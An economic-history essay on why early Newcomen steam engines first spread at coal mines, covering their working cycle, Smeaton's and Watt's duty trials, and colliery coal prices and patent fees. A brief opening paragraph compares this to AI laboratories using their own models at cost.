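# Newcomen engines at collieries: cheap pithead coal and the first users of a wasteful technology

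## How the Newcomen engine worked and why mines needed it

The Newcomen engine, or atmospheric engine, was the first steam engine to succeed in industry. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth in Devon, and his partner John Calley set it to work in 1712, pumping water out of a mine near Dudley Castle in the English Midlands. It had a boiler, a piston in a cylinder, and a large rocking beam that drove pumps down the shaft. It burned a great deal of coal for the work it did. Figures in Nuvolari's *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (2004) imply that even in 1769 the average engine turned less than one per cent of the heat in its fuel into lifted water. Yet mine owners adopted it quickly, and it suited coal mines best.

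The Newcomen engine's great fault was how much fuel it burned, so it first did well at the collieries that produced the fuel. People now ask whether something similar is true of AI laboratories, which build large AI models and also use them heavily in their own work. A laboratory running its own model pays for chips and electricity rather than the price charged to customers, so it may find a use worthwhile before anyone else does.

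A colliery is a coal mine together with its surface works. The pithead is the surface at the top of the shaft, where the owner has paid to dig the coal and haul it up but not yet to move it by cart or ship. Slack, or small coal, is the fragments and dust left after the large saleable lumps have been removed. The opportunity cost of using something is what it would have earned in its best other use. If a colliery could sell a ton of slack for two shillings, burning that ton costs the owner two shillings, even though no money changes hands. Burning slack that nobody will buy costs next to nothing.

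### Water in the mines

Mines dug below the water table fill with water. As miners exhausted the shallow seams and followed the coal down, more water came in and had to be raised further. *A History of Coal Mining in Great Britain* (Galloway, 1882) puts the common depth of shafts in the north of England around 1700 at twenty to thirty fathoms (120 to 180 feet), with a few at fifty or sixty. The wet rock usually reached down to between fifty and a hundred fathoms, so most of these pits lay wholly inside it. In the deeper pits, miners had some success holding the water back with watertight timber linings. Elsewhere water was a constant problem, and some owners abandoned their pits because of it.

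The cheapest remedy was to let the water drain by gravity. Where a mine lay under high ground, miners drove a drainage tunnel, or adit, from the workings out to a lower valley. Some adits ran for two miles or more, according to Ferguson in *The Origins of the Steam Engine*. But an adit drains only the workings above it, so miners had to lift water from deeper workings at least as far as the adit.

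A water wheel could raise the water if there was a stream. Some mines set the wheel underground, fed it from the surface and let the spent water leave by the adit. The wheel usually drove an endless chain of buckets. According to Galloway, half the water spilled or leaked before it reached the top, and when a bolt broke, the whole chain fell to the bottom of the pit. Piston pumps worked better and began to replace the buckets in the first decade of the eighteenth century, but they still needed a source of power, and few collieries had a stream in the right place. Several in Scotland tried windmills, which were powerful enough in a wind but let the mine flood in a long calm.

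That left the horse gin, or whim, in which horses walked in a circle and turned a drum that wound barrels of water up the shaft. Collieries could build a gin anywhere, but feeding the horses was expensive, and some collieries kept as many as fifty just to raise water. John Desaguliers, a popular lecturer on science in Newcomen's day, reported that an engine at Griff colliery in Warwickshire replaced fifty horses that had cost at least £900 a year, and that the engine's coal, attendance and repairs never cost more than £150 a year.

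The engine at Griff replaced fifty horses, but horses worked in relays. Northern pits used four shifts of two to wind up their coal, and if the horses at Griff kept similar hours, only a dozen or so were pulling at any moment. The £150 leaves out the cost of building the engine and depends on the price Griff put on its own coal. Ferguson considered Desaguliers a kind of press agent for science. The sixfold saving is probably best taken as a rough figure, though even half of it would have impressed a mine owner.

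Mines on the Continent had managed better without steam than British ones. From about 1540, engineers in Saxony and Slovakia developed a system of water-powered pumps, the *Stangenkunst*, which by 1600 could drain a mine to 700 or 800 feet. Attempts to bring it to Britain failed. Nuvolari cites two historians' interpretations of this. Hollister-Short argued that England in 1700 was 100 to 150 years behind in pumping, and that steam spread fast because it closed the gap. Harris accepted a smaller lag, but pointed out that the terrain and streams at many British mines didn't suit the continental system anyway. Nuvolari thinks it very plausible that steam would have spread more slowly against good competition. On either interpretation, cheap fuel was not the engine's only advantage, since many pits would otherwise have needed large numbers of horses to work their pumps.

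### Savery's pump

Thomas Savery, a Devon gentleman, patented a steam pump in 1698 and advertised it to mine managers in a 1702 pamphlet, *The Miner's Friend*. The pump had no piston. An attendant let steam into a closed iron vessel and then poured cold water over the outside. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed water from below up a pipe into the vessel. The attendant then let in high-pressure steam to force the water out and up a second pipe.

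Both halves of this cycle limited how high the pump could raise water. Air pressure cannot hold up a column of water taller than about 32 feet, and in practice the pump drew water about 20 feet, according to Linda Hall Library's *Thomas Savery*. Steam could then push it another 30 feet or so before the joints and boiler seams were in danger of bursting. Galloway allows 60 to 80 feet in all, but even then one of the deeper pits would have needed five or six pumps, each feeding the next.

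Each pump also had to sit close to the water it raised, so its furnace was underground, where the coal might give off firedamp, an explosive gas. According to the *Compleat Collier*, a 1708 treatise on the Newcastle pits, few northern owners were likely to risk it. A few mines tried the pump, but its main market was supplying water to estates and country houses, according to *July 2, 1698* (2018), a short history from the American Physical Society.

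Savery's patent mattered to mining for longer than his pump did. He had worded it so broadly that it covered any raising of water by fire, and Parliament extended it to 1733. Newcomen's engine worked on a different principle but still fell under it. Newcomen went into partnership with Savery, though historians disagree about whether he had to or simply welcomed the patent's protection.

### One stroke of the engine

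Newcomen kept the steam away from the mine water. The steam worked a piston at the surface, and a long string of wooden rods carried the motion down the shaft to ordinary pumps. Raising water from a greater depth now required longer rods and a bigger cylinder, but not dangerously high steam pressure.

The beam was a massive oak timber that rocked like a see-saw on the wall of the engine house. A chain at its indoor end held the piston, which slid in an upright, open-topped cylinder directly above the boiler. Another chain at the outdoor end held the pump rods. The rods outweighed the piston, so at rest the outdoor end hung down and the piston stood at the top of the cylinder.

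As the piston rose to that position, a valve let steam into the space beneath it. The steam's pressure was barely above that of the air, so it did not push the piston up, although popular accounts often say it did. Rolt and Allen (1977), in *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen*, point out that the rising piston helped to suck the steam out of the boiler. When the cylinder was full, the valve closed and a jet of cold water sprayed into the steam, which condensed into a little water and left a partial vacuum. The air above the piston, pressing down with about fifteen pounds on every square inch, now met much less resistance from below and pushed the piston down. The far end of the beam went up, and the rods lifted the water in the mine.

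Then the steam valve opened again. The steam evened out the pressure, blew the spent water out through a drainpipe and drove any stray air through a small outlet called the snifting valve, named for the noise it made. The pump rods sank under their own weight, raising the piston, and the cycle began again. As the beam moved, a rod hanging from it opened and closed the valves automatically.

Denis Papin, a French scientist working partly in England, had already published a design in 1690 in which steam condensed under a piston and the air pushed the piston down. Papin boiled the water in the cylinder itself and then waited for it all to cool. Newcomen added a separate boiler and sprayed a jet of cold water into the cylinder. Ferguson reckons that the jet raised the speed from three or four strokes a minute to twelve or fourteen. Newcomen may have discovered the jet by accident. Marten Triewald,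 a Swedish engineer who built engines near Newcastle, reported that an early trial version had a jacket of cold water around the cylinder. The jacket leaked inwards, and the piston came down so violently that it broke its chain and smashed the bottom of the cylinder.

By 1712, possibly after one or more failures in Cornwall, Newcomen had an engine he could sell. The Dudley engine had a cylinder 21 inches across and 7 feet 10 inches high. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Chapter 2*, it made twelve strokes a minute, and each stroke raised ten gallons of water from a depth of 153 feet to an adit. Ten gallons weigh a hundred pounds, so each stroke did 15,300 foot-pounds of work, and the engine produced about five and a half horsepower. Running continuously, it would have raised about 770 tons of water a day.

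These figures can be checked against the work done by the piston. Ferguson takes the useful vacuum as half an atmosphere, which gives a pull of roughly 2,500 pounds on a 21-inch piston. Over a six-foot stroke, that is 15,000 foot-pounds, almost exactly the work done on the water, which leaves nothing to overcome friction. The stroke was a little longer than six feet, which may account for the extra work needed.

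The stroke rate is less certain. Rolt and Allen argue that the earliest engines ran more slowly, perhaps at six to ten strokes a minute, because the boilers could not keep up. Newcomen believed that more water in the boiler meant more steam, but steam output depends on the area the fire can heat. The Dudley boiler was therefore tall and narrow, about six feet high on a base 4 feet 4 inches across, and held some 680 gallons. A float inside it held back the jet of cold water until the steam had recovered, so the engine paused between strokes. Better boilers and a cord that tripped the jet directly removed the pause. The early picture of the Dudley engine, Science Museum Group's *Barney's Print of the Steam Engine at Dudley Castle*, dates from 1719 and includes both the float and the cord, so twelve strokes may have been the pace of an improved engine. Rolt and Allen admit that their sequence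 is partly conjecture. The print is not wholly reliable either, since it puts the furnace door well above the fireman's reach.

### Where the heat went

Twelve times a minute, the jet that made the vacuum also chilled the large brass cylinder. The first steam to enter afterwards condensed on the cold metal, warming it without filling the cylinder. The cylinder could fill only once its walls were hot, and the next jet then cooled them again. The boiler therefore had to make much more steam at every stroke than the cylinder held.

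Using less cold water saved steam but weakened the stroke. Water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, so if the cylinder stayed hot, part of the spray turned to steam and spoiled the vacuum. Because a colder cylinder gave a stronger stroke but wasted more steam, engineers settled on a warm cylinder and a poor vacuum. Newcomen had at first counted on a net pressure of about nine and a half pounds per square inch of piston, but the working figure fell to about seven once the engines ran faster.

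James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, worked out this dilemma in the 1760s and solved it by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. The first full-sized Watt engines went to work in the mid-1770s. For some sixty years before that, mine owners had no more economical steam engine to buy. Their alternatives to a Newcomen engine were using horses or water power, or leaving the coal under water.

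The engine's waste of fuel mattered far less at a colliery than elsewhere. Linda Hall Library's *Thomas Newcomen* (2021) says the engine drained mines well enough so long as there was "plenty of junk coal", and Nuvolari likewise finds that fuel consumption was not a serious limitation where coal was cheap. It was a serious limitation in the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, where coal came by sea.

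The same cycle kept the engine from driving machinery. A pump can work in jerks, but a winding drum or a mill needs to turn steadily. The engine pulled in only one direction, since a chain cannot push, and it pulled unevenly. The piston started down slowly, sped up as the resistance fell, then came back up faster under the weight of the rods. Nothing fixed the length of the stroke, which depended on how the engineman had set the pegs that worked the valves.

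Joseph Oxley tried to wind coal by steam at Hartley colliery, in the north of England, in 1763. When Watt saw the machine five years later, it ran sluggishly and irregularly and often broke down. Walker colliery on the Tyne had a pumping engine with a cylinder more than six feet across, which drained a shaft 600 feet deep, but it still used eight trotting horses to bring up the coal. Deeper pits eventually adopted an indirect method, in which the engine pumped water into a raised cistern and the water ran down over a wheel that wound the coal. This method wasted energy in both the engine and the wheel.

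### Who could build one

Craftsmen in a mining district already had the skills to build most of a Newcomen engine. Carpenters shaped the beam and cut the pump rods from fir or mast timber. Masons built the engine house, which also supported the beam. The boiler probably derived from the brewer's copper, and it did not need to be very strong because the steam pressure was so low. The parts did not have to line up precisely, since the chains joining the piston and rods to the beam allowed for small misalignments.

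The cylinder was the hardest part to make. No workshop could machine a bore that large, so men smoothed it by hand. Newcomen sealed the gaps around the piston with a leather disc on top and a layer of water over that, which kept air from leaking into the vacuum. Later builders packed the edge with soft hemp. Cardwell, a historian of technology quoted by Nuvolari, concluded that local craftsmen could make nearly everything and that only the cylinder and one or two other components might have to come from a specialist foundry. In 1721 the engineer Henry Beighton published a table in an almanac, the *Ladies' Diary*, giving builders the cylinder and pump diameters needed to raise a given quantity of water from a given depth.

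Cardwell also held that minding the engine took no great skill. That is true of a well-adjusted engine on an ordinary day, but Rolt and Allen record enough mishaps to qualify the claim. If the attendant let the water in the boiler run low, the copper overheated and the seams failed; the engine at Austhorpe in Yorkshire reportedly burned out four boilers in four years. Air carried in with the steam could collect in the cylinder until the engine slowed and stopped. Enginemen called this wind-logging, and it puzzled Newcomen until he added the snifting valve. Someone also had to rebalance the beam whenever the mine went deeper and the rods grew longer.

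A careful man on site could learn to manage these troubles, and few of them put lives at risk, because low-pressure steam did not burst boilers the way Savery's higher-pressure steam did. Once an engine was running reliably, it ran for years with very little spent on upkeep. In most places coal was the largest running cost.

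## Engine trials and the coal the engine burned

Engineers compared the coal consumption of steam engines by their duty. This was the weight of water an engine lifted, in pounds, multiplied by the height in feet, for each bushel of coal it burned. Pole (1844), in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, credits Watt with introducing the measure and explains how to take it. The tester calculated how much water the engine raised per stroke, read the number of strokes from a counter, and recorded the bushels of coal put into the furnace over the same period. Before Watt's measure came into use, the civil engineer John Smeaton, who made the most thorough trials of Newcomen engines, recorded his results in other units, which later writers converted.

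Nuvolari, following the economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann, gives two rules for converting duty into modern measures. With coal of average quality, an engine with a duty of *n* million foot-pounds per bushel converts about 0.15*n* per cent of the heat in its fuel into the work of lifting water. It burns about 170/*n* pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, which is the work one horsepower does in an hour.

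The coal rule is simple arithmetic. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or 1.98 million an hour, so an engine that gets *n* million foot-pounds from a bushel burns 1.98/*n* bushels per horsepower-hour. A bushel of Newcastle coal weighed 84 pounds, which gives 166/*n* pounds, or roughly 170/*n*. The heat rule depends on an estimate of the energy in the coal. If a duty of one million is 0.15 per cent of the heat, a bushel must have held about 670 million foot-pounds, of which even the best Newcomen engines turned fewer than ten million into work.

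### Fifteen engines around Newcastle

In 1769 Smeaton set out to learn how well existing engines worked. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project, he listed about a hundred built on or near the Newcastle coalfield since the start of the century. Many had worn out, but fifty-seven were still running, with a combined power of perhaps 1,188 horsepower. Smeaton suspected that they did little work for their size and burned a lot of coal, and he calculated the performance of fifteen engines in the district.

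The fifteen engines had an average duty of 5.59 million. Multiplying by 0.15 gives an efficiency of 0.84 per cent, and dividing 170 by 5.59 gives about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. At that rate, one 84-pound bushel would have raised some sixteen tons of water from the 153-foot depth of the mine near Dudley. Pole gives the best engine a duty of 7.44 million and the worst 3.22 million, so one owner could need more than twice as much coal as another in the same coalfield to do the same pumping with the same type of engine.

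The fifty-seven working engines averaged about 21 horsepower. At 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, an engine of that size burned around 630 pounds an hour, or nearly seven tons in 24 hours of continuous pumping.

The fifteen engines may not have been typical. Science Museum Group's *Atmospheric Engine by John Smeaton, 1772* describes them as some of the best-performing engines, in which case the ordinary Newcastle engine burned even more than 30 pounds. But one of the fifteen had a duty of 3.22 million, which would make it a strange choice for a list of the best, and Pole mentions no such selection. Smeaton later tested one more engine in the district, an old one at Long Benton colliery that he was about to replace. Its duty was 4.6 million, below the average of the fifteen, but it was probably a poor specimen.

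### Smeaton's experiments

Smeaton designed a Newcomen engine for a London waterworks in 1767, but its performance disappointed him, so between 1770 and 1772 he ran an experimental engine at his home at Austhorpe, near Leeds. According to Masterton (2024), in *Smeaton vs Watt*, he made 130 tests, changing one thing at a time. He varied the load on the piston, the timing of the valves, the nozzle that sprayed the cold water, the insulation of the piston and the type of coal. He also tried heating the boiler's water supply with the warm water from the cylinder.

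The best load for the piston was hard to determine without experiments, because a heavily loaded piston lifts more water at each stroke but moves more slowly. Smeaton had seen engines carrying anything from under five pounds to over ten pounds on each square inch of piston. He pointed out in *Reports of the late John Smeaton* that an engine loaded at five pounds does as much work as one loaded at ten if its piston travels twice as far in a minute. The best builders had lately settled on about seven pounds. Smeaton's own "very laborious experiments" led him to a figure slightly under eight.

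That discussion comes from Smeaton's 1779 report on a colliery engine at Kinnaird in Scotland. Those arguing over the engine's power had considered the width of the cylinder and the size of the pumps but had ignored the speed. Smeaton found that the piston made a little over eleven six-foot strokes a minute, about 67 feet in all. He reckoned that in a properly proportioned engine with the same cylinder, the piston would travel nearly 84 feet a minute and the engine would do a quarter more work. He had seen the engine in 1769, when it had a smaller cylinder, and thought it was then doing as much for its size as most engines did. Ordinary engines could evidently be improved without any new invention.

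Smeaton also expected to save coal at Kinnaird, although a more powerful engine does not always burn less. He advised the owners to build a larger engine to his own design. He wrote that it would burn no more coal an hour than the existing one and would finish the day's pumping in under fifteen hours. This forecast carries less weight than a trial because Smeaton was recommending his own design.

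Long Benton, a colliery near Newcastle, had an inefficient old engine. Its new engine is usually dated 1772, when Smeaton received the commission, but Grace's Guide's *John Smeaton* dates its first work to February 1774. This agrees with Smeaton's own statement that his improvements came into use at the beginning of that year. The cylinder was about 53 inches across, and Grace's Guide's *Long Benton Colliery* rates the engine at 40 horsepower.

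Nuvolari and Pole both give the new engine a duty of 9.45 million, or an efficiency of 1.4 per cent and 18 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Pole took the number from the engineer John Farey, who published a treatise on steam engines in 1827. Grace's Guide gives 9.1 million, or about 19 pounds. The two figures differ little, and both are about double the old engine's 4.6 million. Running continuously at 40 horsepower, the new engine would have burned a little under eight tons of coal a day, and an engine as wasteful as the old one would have burned about sixteen.

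The size of Smeaton's improvement depends on the engine chosen for comparison. His engine had twice the duty of the one it replaced, but it beat the average of the fifteen by about 70 per cent and the best of them by only 27 per cent. Pole credits him with raising the average duty of atmospheric engines from seven million to about ten million, which looks like an overestimate. One of Pole's supporting figures, 10.6 million for an engine at the Russian naval base of Kronstadt, is what Smeaton promised before building it.

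Pole found no new device in Smeaton's engines and attributed the gain to better proportions alone. Nuvolari also credits better workmanship. Smeaton designed a machine for boring cylinders at the Carron ironworks in Scotland, and the more accurate cylinders it produced reduced friction and heat loss.

### The Watt engine

The Watt engine soon became more efficient than Smeaton's. Nuvolari gives its duty as 18 million at first and 26 million once Watt had settled the design. The first figure corresponds to an efficiency of 2.7 per cent, or about 9.4 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and the second to 3.9 per cent, or about 6.5 pounds.

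Smeaton doubted the first reports and tested two Watt engines himself in about 1778. Pole records that Smeaton found a duty of about 18 million for one in Birmingham and about 18.5 million for one in Hull. Smeaton concluded that Watt's engines did twice as much work per bushel of coal as his own improved ones. Because Smeaton was a rival, his conclusion is good evidence that the early figure was real.

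The later figure of 26 million is closer to the best Watt engines than to the ordinary ones. Pole reports an average of 19.6 million for seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall in 1793. In 1798 a committee appointed to settle a dispute about performance collected results for twenty-three engines. Excluding two suspect results, the average was 15.8 million. The best of the remaining engines reached 27.5 million. The worst, with a cylinder less than fifteen inches across, reached 6.1 million, little more than the average Newcastle engine of 1769. Nuvolari cites a report of 32 and 35 million for two Watt engines in 1792, but Pole found no surviving accounts to support a similar claim.

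| Engine | Duty (millions) | Heat turned into lifted water | Coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst of fifteen, Newcastle, 1769 | 3.22 | 0.48% | 53 lb |
| Old engine at Long Benton | 4.6 | 0.69% | 37 lb |
| Average of fifteen, Newcastle, 1769 | 5.59 | 0.84% | 30 lb |
| Best of fifteen, Newcastle, 1769 | 7.44 | 1.1% | 23 lb |
| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton | 9.45 | 1.4% | 18 lb |
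| Watt engine, early | 18 | 2.7% | 9.4 lb |
| Watt engine, later | 26 | 3.9% | 6.5 lb |

Watt's engine, with a duty of 26 million, was more than four times as efficient as the average Newcastle engine, but less than three times as efficient as Smeaton's engine at Long Benton. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, had a commercial reason to prefer a weak standard of comparison, because they charged mine owners a share of the fuel their engines saved. They agreed with the Cornish mines to use a pair of older engines with a duty of about seven million as the standard. Watt admitted the commercial motive in a letter to Smeaton that Pole quotes: "our own interest makes us except your improved engines".

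### Whether engineers got better

A few well-known trials cannot show whether engineers in general were learning to save coal. To test this, Kitsikopoulos (2017), in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, used 111 fuel rates recorded from working Newcomen and Watt engines. Two respected experts of the time had drawn up tables of the coal that an engine of a given horsepower ought to burn. Kitsikopoulos plotted the recorded rates against curves of these ideal rates. If engineers were improving, the recorded rates should move closer to the curves over time. Because the ideal rate depends on horsepower, this method also avoids mistaking a change in engine size for a change in skill.

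For about twenty-five years after each type of engine appeared, the recorded rates moved closer to the ideal and away again, with no steady trend. After that they improved consistently. Kitsikopoulos attributes the pattern to learning by doing, since engineers had no formal training in the work and needed time to get used to each new type. Engineers were also scarce at first, with not many more than a dozen putting up engines between 1706 and 1775. There were at least sixty in the last quarter of the century, after high wages had drawn people in from related trades.

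The study has only 111 observations for two types of engine over most of a century. The Watt engine came into use in the mid-1770s, so the study, which ends in about 1800, covers only its first twenty-five years. The evidence of steady improvement probably comes mainly from the Newcomen engines.

For those engines, the finding seems to conflict with Pole's view that the atmospheric engine hardly improved between about 1720 and Smeaton's work half a century later, but Pole was writing about the design. An engine of the same design could burn less coal if it was built more accurately and fired more carefully. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *Engineering Skills and the Efficiency of Steam Engines During Watt's Patent*, attributes fuel savings to the people who ran the engines from day to day as well as to those who built them.

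Colliery owners were already buying Newcomen engines during the first twenty-five years, when fuel rates showed no steady improvement, so falling coal consumption was not what persuaded them.

### Differences in coal and care

All these duties are per bushel, a measure of volume. The Newcastle bushel weighed 84 pounds, but in Cornwall, where mines burned Welsh coal, it weighed 94. An engine doing the same work per pound of coal would therefore show a duty 12 per cent higher in Cornwall. Smeaton's 1779 average for Cornish engines, 7.1 million, is about 6.3 million at the Newcastle weight. A witness told an 1830 parliamentary inquiry that the bushel "varies just as the Circumstances under which it is taken", and gave weights of 77½ and 80 pounds (British History Online, *Coal Trade*).

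The weight of a bushel also depended on the size of the pieces. In June 1830 The Spectator reported that coal measuring five bushels in a solid mass filled seven and a half when broken into good-sized pieces, and nine when broken very small. By those proportions, a bushel of very small coal weighs a sixth less than a bushel of larger pieces. Real slack may have packed more tightly, with dust filling the gaps. Where a bushel of slack did weigh less, a colliery engine burning it would have had a lower duty than the same engine burning larger coal, even if it got as much work from every pound.

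Coal also varied in the heat it gave, so an engine burning poor coal needed more of it to make the same steam. Smeaton included different coals in his tests at Austhorpe. The 0.15 rule assumes average coal, so the true efficiency of the Newcastle engines was higher than 0.84 per cent if their coal was worse than average and lower if it was better. The amount of water raised is also uncertain, because a tester who calculated it from the width and stroke of the pumps would have included water that leaked back down.

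An engine on trial may also have been in better order than others nearby. Smeaton's engine at Austhorpe stood beside his house and had an expert in charge. A colliery burning slack it could not sell had little to gain from paying a more careful fireman. Pole thought that Cornish engines were probably better made and more carefully tended than those at coal mines, because Cornish owners paid so much more for coal. If so, the low duties around Newcastle were partly a result of cheap coal.

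Duty is based on bushels of coal, regardless of their price, and leaves out the cost of buying and repairing the engine. The average Newcastle engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and the early Watt engine about 9.4. The Newcastle engine would still have had the lower fuel bill if its coal cost less than three-tenths as much per ton as the Watt engine's. Smeaton, who had measured both types, believed for some time that his own engine could compete with Watt's where coal was cheap, according to Masterton.

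## Colliery records and the price of pithead fuel

Account books, leases and letters give some idea of what coal was worth at the pithead, but they survive in useful detail for only a few collieries.

Among collieries with Newcomen engines, Griff in Warwickshire, where an engine replaced fifty horses, is the best documented. Its owners, the Newdigate family, left unusually full papers. *Men and Mining in Warwickshire* (White, 1970) uses them to work out what Griff sold, to whom and for how much, and *Economic Growth in Eighteenth Century Warwickshire* (White, 1972) follows the colliery to the end of the century. For the north-east, *The First Engines in the Durham Coalfield* (Hughes, 1949) prints letters from 1715 to 1725 in which coal owners near Newcastle bargained for engines.

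These records are hard to use. Collieries sold coal by volume, and White found that loads offered at the same price could differ in weight by as much as 100 per cent. Some evidence comes from people with money at stake, such as owners haggling over a royalty or parties to a lawsuit with what White calls "conveniently elastic memories". Prices for large coal are much easier to find than prices for slack, so historians usually have to infer the value of an engine's fuel.

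### Large coal and slack

Cutting, hauling and tipping coal always breaks some of it into small pieces, called slack. At Griff, households and innkeepers bought coal at the pithead, and smiths and brickmakers took the large pieces, or "great coal". Lime burners, the parish workhouse and poorer people nearby bought large quantities of slack, which the colliery called "sleek". Slack therefore sold mainly to people who lived close by or could not afford anything better.

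From 1687 to 1730, large coal at Griff usually cost between 2.6 and 4 pence a hundredweight (112 pounds) at the pithead. In Coventry, six miles away, buyers occasionally paid 12 to 14 pence. Pithead prices in Somerset were about the same as at Griff. Bulley, in *To Mendip for Coal*, gives an average of 3 pence a bushel around 1680, and a bushel there weighed roughly a hundredweight.

Much of the difference in coal prices between pit and town was the cost of carriage. A Coventry baker testified in 1684 that coal from Hawkesbury sold in the city for up to 8 pence a hundredweight in summer. Coal from Bedworth, nearly three miles further off, cost 10 to 12 pence. That suggests carriage cost about a penny a mile for each hundredweight, although Bedworth coal fetched those prices when the other pits were idle, so scarcity explains some of the difference.

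A hundredweight of slack took up as much of a cart as a hundredweight of good coal and cost as much to move, so the further coal had to travel, the less point there was in sending anything but the best. Suppose large coal was worth 3 pence at the pit and slack 1 penny. Carting each six miles to Coventry at a penny a mile would raise the prices to 9 pence and 7 pence. Slack would go from a third of the price of large coal to more than three-quarters, and few households would have put up with slack to save 2 pence.

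Moving coal by ship was far cheaper than moving it by cart. The historian J. U. Nef, whom White cites, reckoned that taking coal 300 miles by sea from Newcastle to London usually cost no more than taking it three or four miles by land. But coal sent by sea was taxed, and because the tax was a fixed sum for a given quantity, it added proportionately more to the price of poor coal. London buyers could also be choosy. George Liddell, a partner in several collieries near Newcastle, wrote in 1717 that none of the coal from one of them, Farnacres, was fit for the London market.

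| Coal | Place and date | Pence per hundredweight | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Griff, large | Pithead, 1687–1730 | 2.6–4 | White |
| Kilmersdon, Somerset | Pithead, about 1680 | 3 | Bulley |
| Good Tyneside coal | Near Newcastle, 1717 | 2.5–2.7 | Hughes |
| Farnacres, average | Near Newcastle, 1717 | 1.7 | Hughes |
| Hawkesbury | Coventry, summer 1684 | up to 8 | White |
| Bedworth | Coventry, 1684 | 10–12 | White |
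| Griff, at its dearest | Coventry, 1687–1730 | 12–14 | White |
| Griff | Pithead, 1779 | 5–6 | White |
| Warwickshire coal | Banbury, by canal, 1778 | 12 | White |

The Tyneside owners sold coal by the chaldron, a measure of volume that held about 53 hundredweight at Newcastle. Their prices were probably for coal at the riverside. If so, they include the cost of getting it there from the pit.

Carriage explains only part of the gap between pithead and Coventry prices. Even the highest Coventry prices were only about three to five times the pithead price of Griff coal, whereas Nef thought that the price of coal probably doubled with every two miles by road, which would make it eight times dearer in the city. When a load of Griff coal sold in Coventry for 7s 2d in March 1687, carriage made up 1s 4d, less than a fifth. Bad weather and idle pits could also push up the price in town.

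### Was slack nearly free?

According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine*, early engines burned coal too broken up to sell. Workers still had to raise it and shovel it into the furnace. Some slack was probably unsaleable, but on Tyneside a good deal of small or poor coal had buyers.

The largest users of "pan coal" were the salt makers at the mouth of the Tyne, who boiled sea water in iron pans. Telford, in *Ownership, Technology and Patterns of Coalmining Activity in Northumberland*, estimates that they burned about 25,000 tonnes a year in the later seventeenth century, when the industry was at its height. Ten engines of the average size Smeaton found around Newcastle would have burned as much if they ran without a break. Some pan coal was a by-product of pits that mainly produced household coal, but much of it came from shallow mines that produced nothing else. If owners sank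 pits just for pan coal, it must have been worth at least the cost of digging.

By the time engines reached Tyneside, the salt trade was past its peak, but salt makers were still buying coal. Liddell complained that Farnacres had to sell them coal at half price, but he did not say half of what. If he meant half of the 11 or 12 shillings a chaldron that good coal fetched, the salt makers paid about 1.3 pence a hundredweight, or a little over 2 shillings a ton. Liddell was trying to negotiate a low royalty and had reason to understate the value of his coal, so the true price may have been higher.

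Collieries could even send slack by road if the carts brought something back. Griff often sent small coal nine miles to Stretton in exchange for lime.

The value of the coal an engine burned could change from one year to the next. Between September 1728 and September 1729, the engines at Griff burned 14.8 per cent of the colliery's output. Large coal was then selling for 6s 8d a ton, which made the fuel expensive on paper, but much of it might have found no buyer at any reasonable price, whatever its size. New pits at Hawkesbury and Bedworth had recently taken two-thirds of Griff's market, and the district was producing more coal than it could sell. The lost sales also help to explain the high percentage, since the engines had to pump the same amount of water however much coal the colliery sold.

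Fifty years later, canals were opening markets further south, and in 1779 Griff was charging between 8s 4d and 10s a ton. White's thesis gives the average consumption of the older atmospheric engines at Griff and Hawkesbury as 55 tons a week, "some of which might conceivably have been sold on the market". The records reveal little more about how much could have been sold. A year's fuel would have been worth between £1,190 and £1,430 if all of it had been saleable at Griff's prices, but would have cost little more than the handling if none of it had been.

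One contract put a value on coal burned at the pithead. In 1776 the Hawkesbury partners ordered a Watt engine to help three atmospheric engines that could no longer keep the mine dry. Boulton later wrote that they had agreed to pay a third of the value of the coal it saved each year. Trials of the old and new engines would establish the saving. Boulton was by then in dispute with the partners over money, but the terms would have made no sense if the coal had been worthless. However, the partners' main worry was flooding, and they may have cared more about the new engine's power than its fuel economy. At Griff, Sir Roger Newdigate considered a Watt engine but kept using atmospheric engines for the rest of the century.

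### Paying for the patent

Until 1733, a colliery might pay more for permission to use an engine than for the coal the engine burned. Savery's patent had passed to a group of investors in London, Newcomen among them, who called themselves the Proprietors. Anyone who wanted an engine had to reach an agreement with them or their agents.

Three tenants from Staffordshire then held Griff: Richard Parrott, his son Stonier, and George Sparrow. In April 1714 Newcomen agreed to build them an engine at his own expense in return for £7 a week, or £364 a year. The engine had to be able to raise 70 hogsheads of water an hour through 47 yards. A licence dated March 1715, which White prints in full, replaced this arrangement. The tenants now paid £420 a year, took over the upkeep of the engine and could build others at their own cost.

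The rent doubled to £840 if the tenants mined coal at two of their three collieries at once. They owed a further £100 for every 5,000 stacks of coal they sold above 20,000 in a year, though White thinks they never sold that many. They also paid 7 shillings a week to an engine tender whom the Proprietors could appoint to keep count of the coal. The Proprietors owned every engine, including any the tenants had paid to build, and could take them all away if the rent was thirty days late. In return, the tenants had a monopoly on the engine for six miles around.

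Griff charged 5s 4d a ton for large coal from 1701 to 1725, so its £420 licence cost as much as 1,575 tons. The colliery sold 16,291 tons in 1704–5, and even in a year that good the licence would have taken nearly a tenth of its income. A small mine could not have paid it. The largest pit on the Kilmersdon estate in Somerset gave its landlord £77 in 1679. The landlord's share was an eighth, so the pit must have sold about £615 worth of coal, and Griff's licence would have taken two-thirds of that.

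Other collieries paid less. Galloway writes in *Annals of Coal Mining and the Coal Trade* (1898) that the patent holders received £250 a year for the engine at Austhorpe in Yorkshire, a fee that included running and maintaining it. The letters that Hughes printed contain several more examples.

| Colliery | Yearly payment | Terms |
|---|---:|---|
| Griff, 1714 | £364 | Newcomen built the engine |
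| Griff, 1715 | £420 | Tenants maintained it and could build more |
| Park, Gateshead, 1715 | £300 | Parrott and Sparrow to supply the engine and share in the colliery |
| Austhorpe | £250 | Patent holders ran and maintained the engine |
| Farnacres, 1717 | £150 (offered) | Owners to pay for the engine |
| Edmonstone, Scotland | £80 | Rent for use of the engine |

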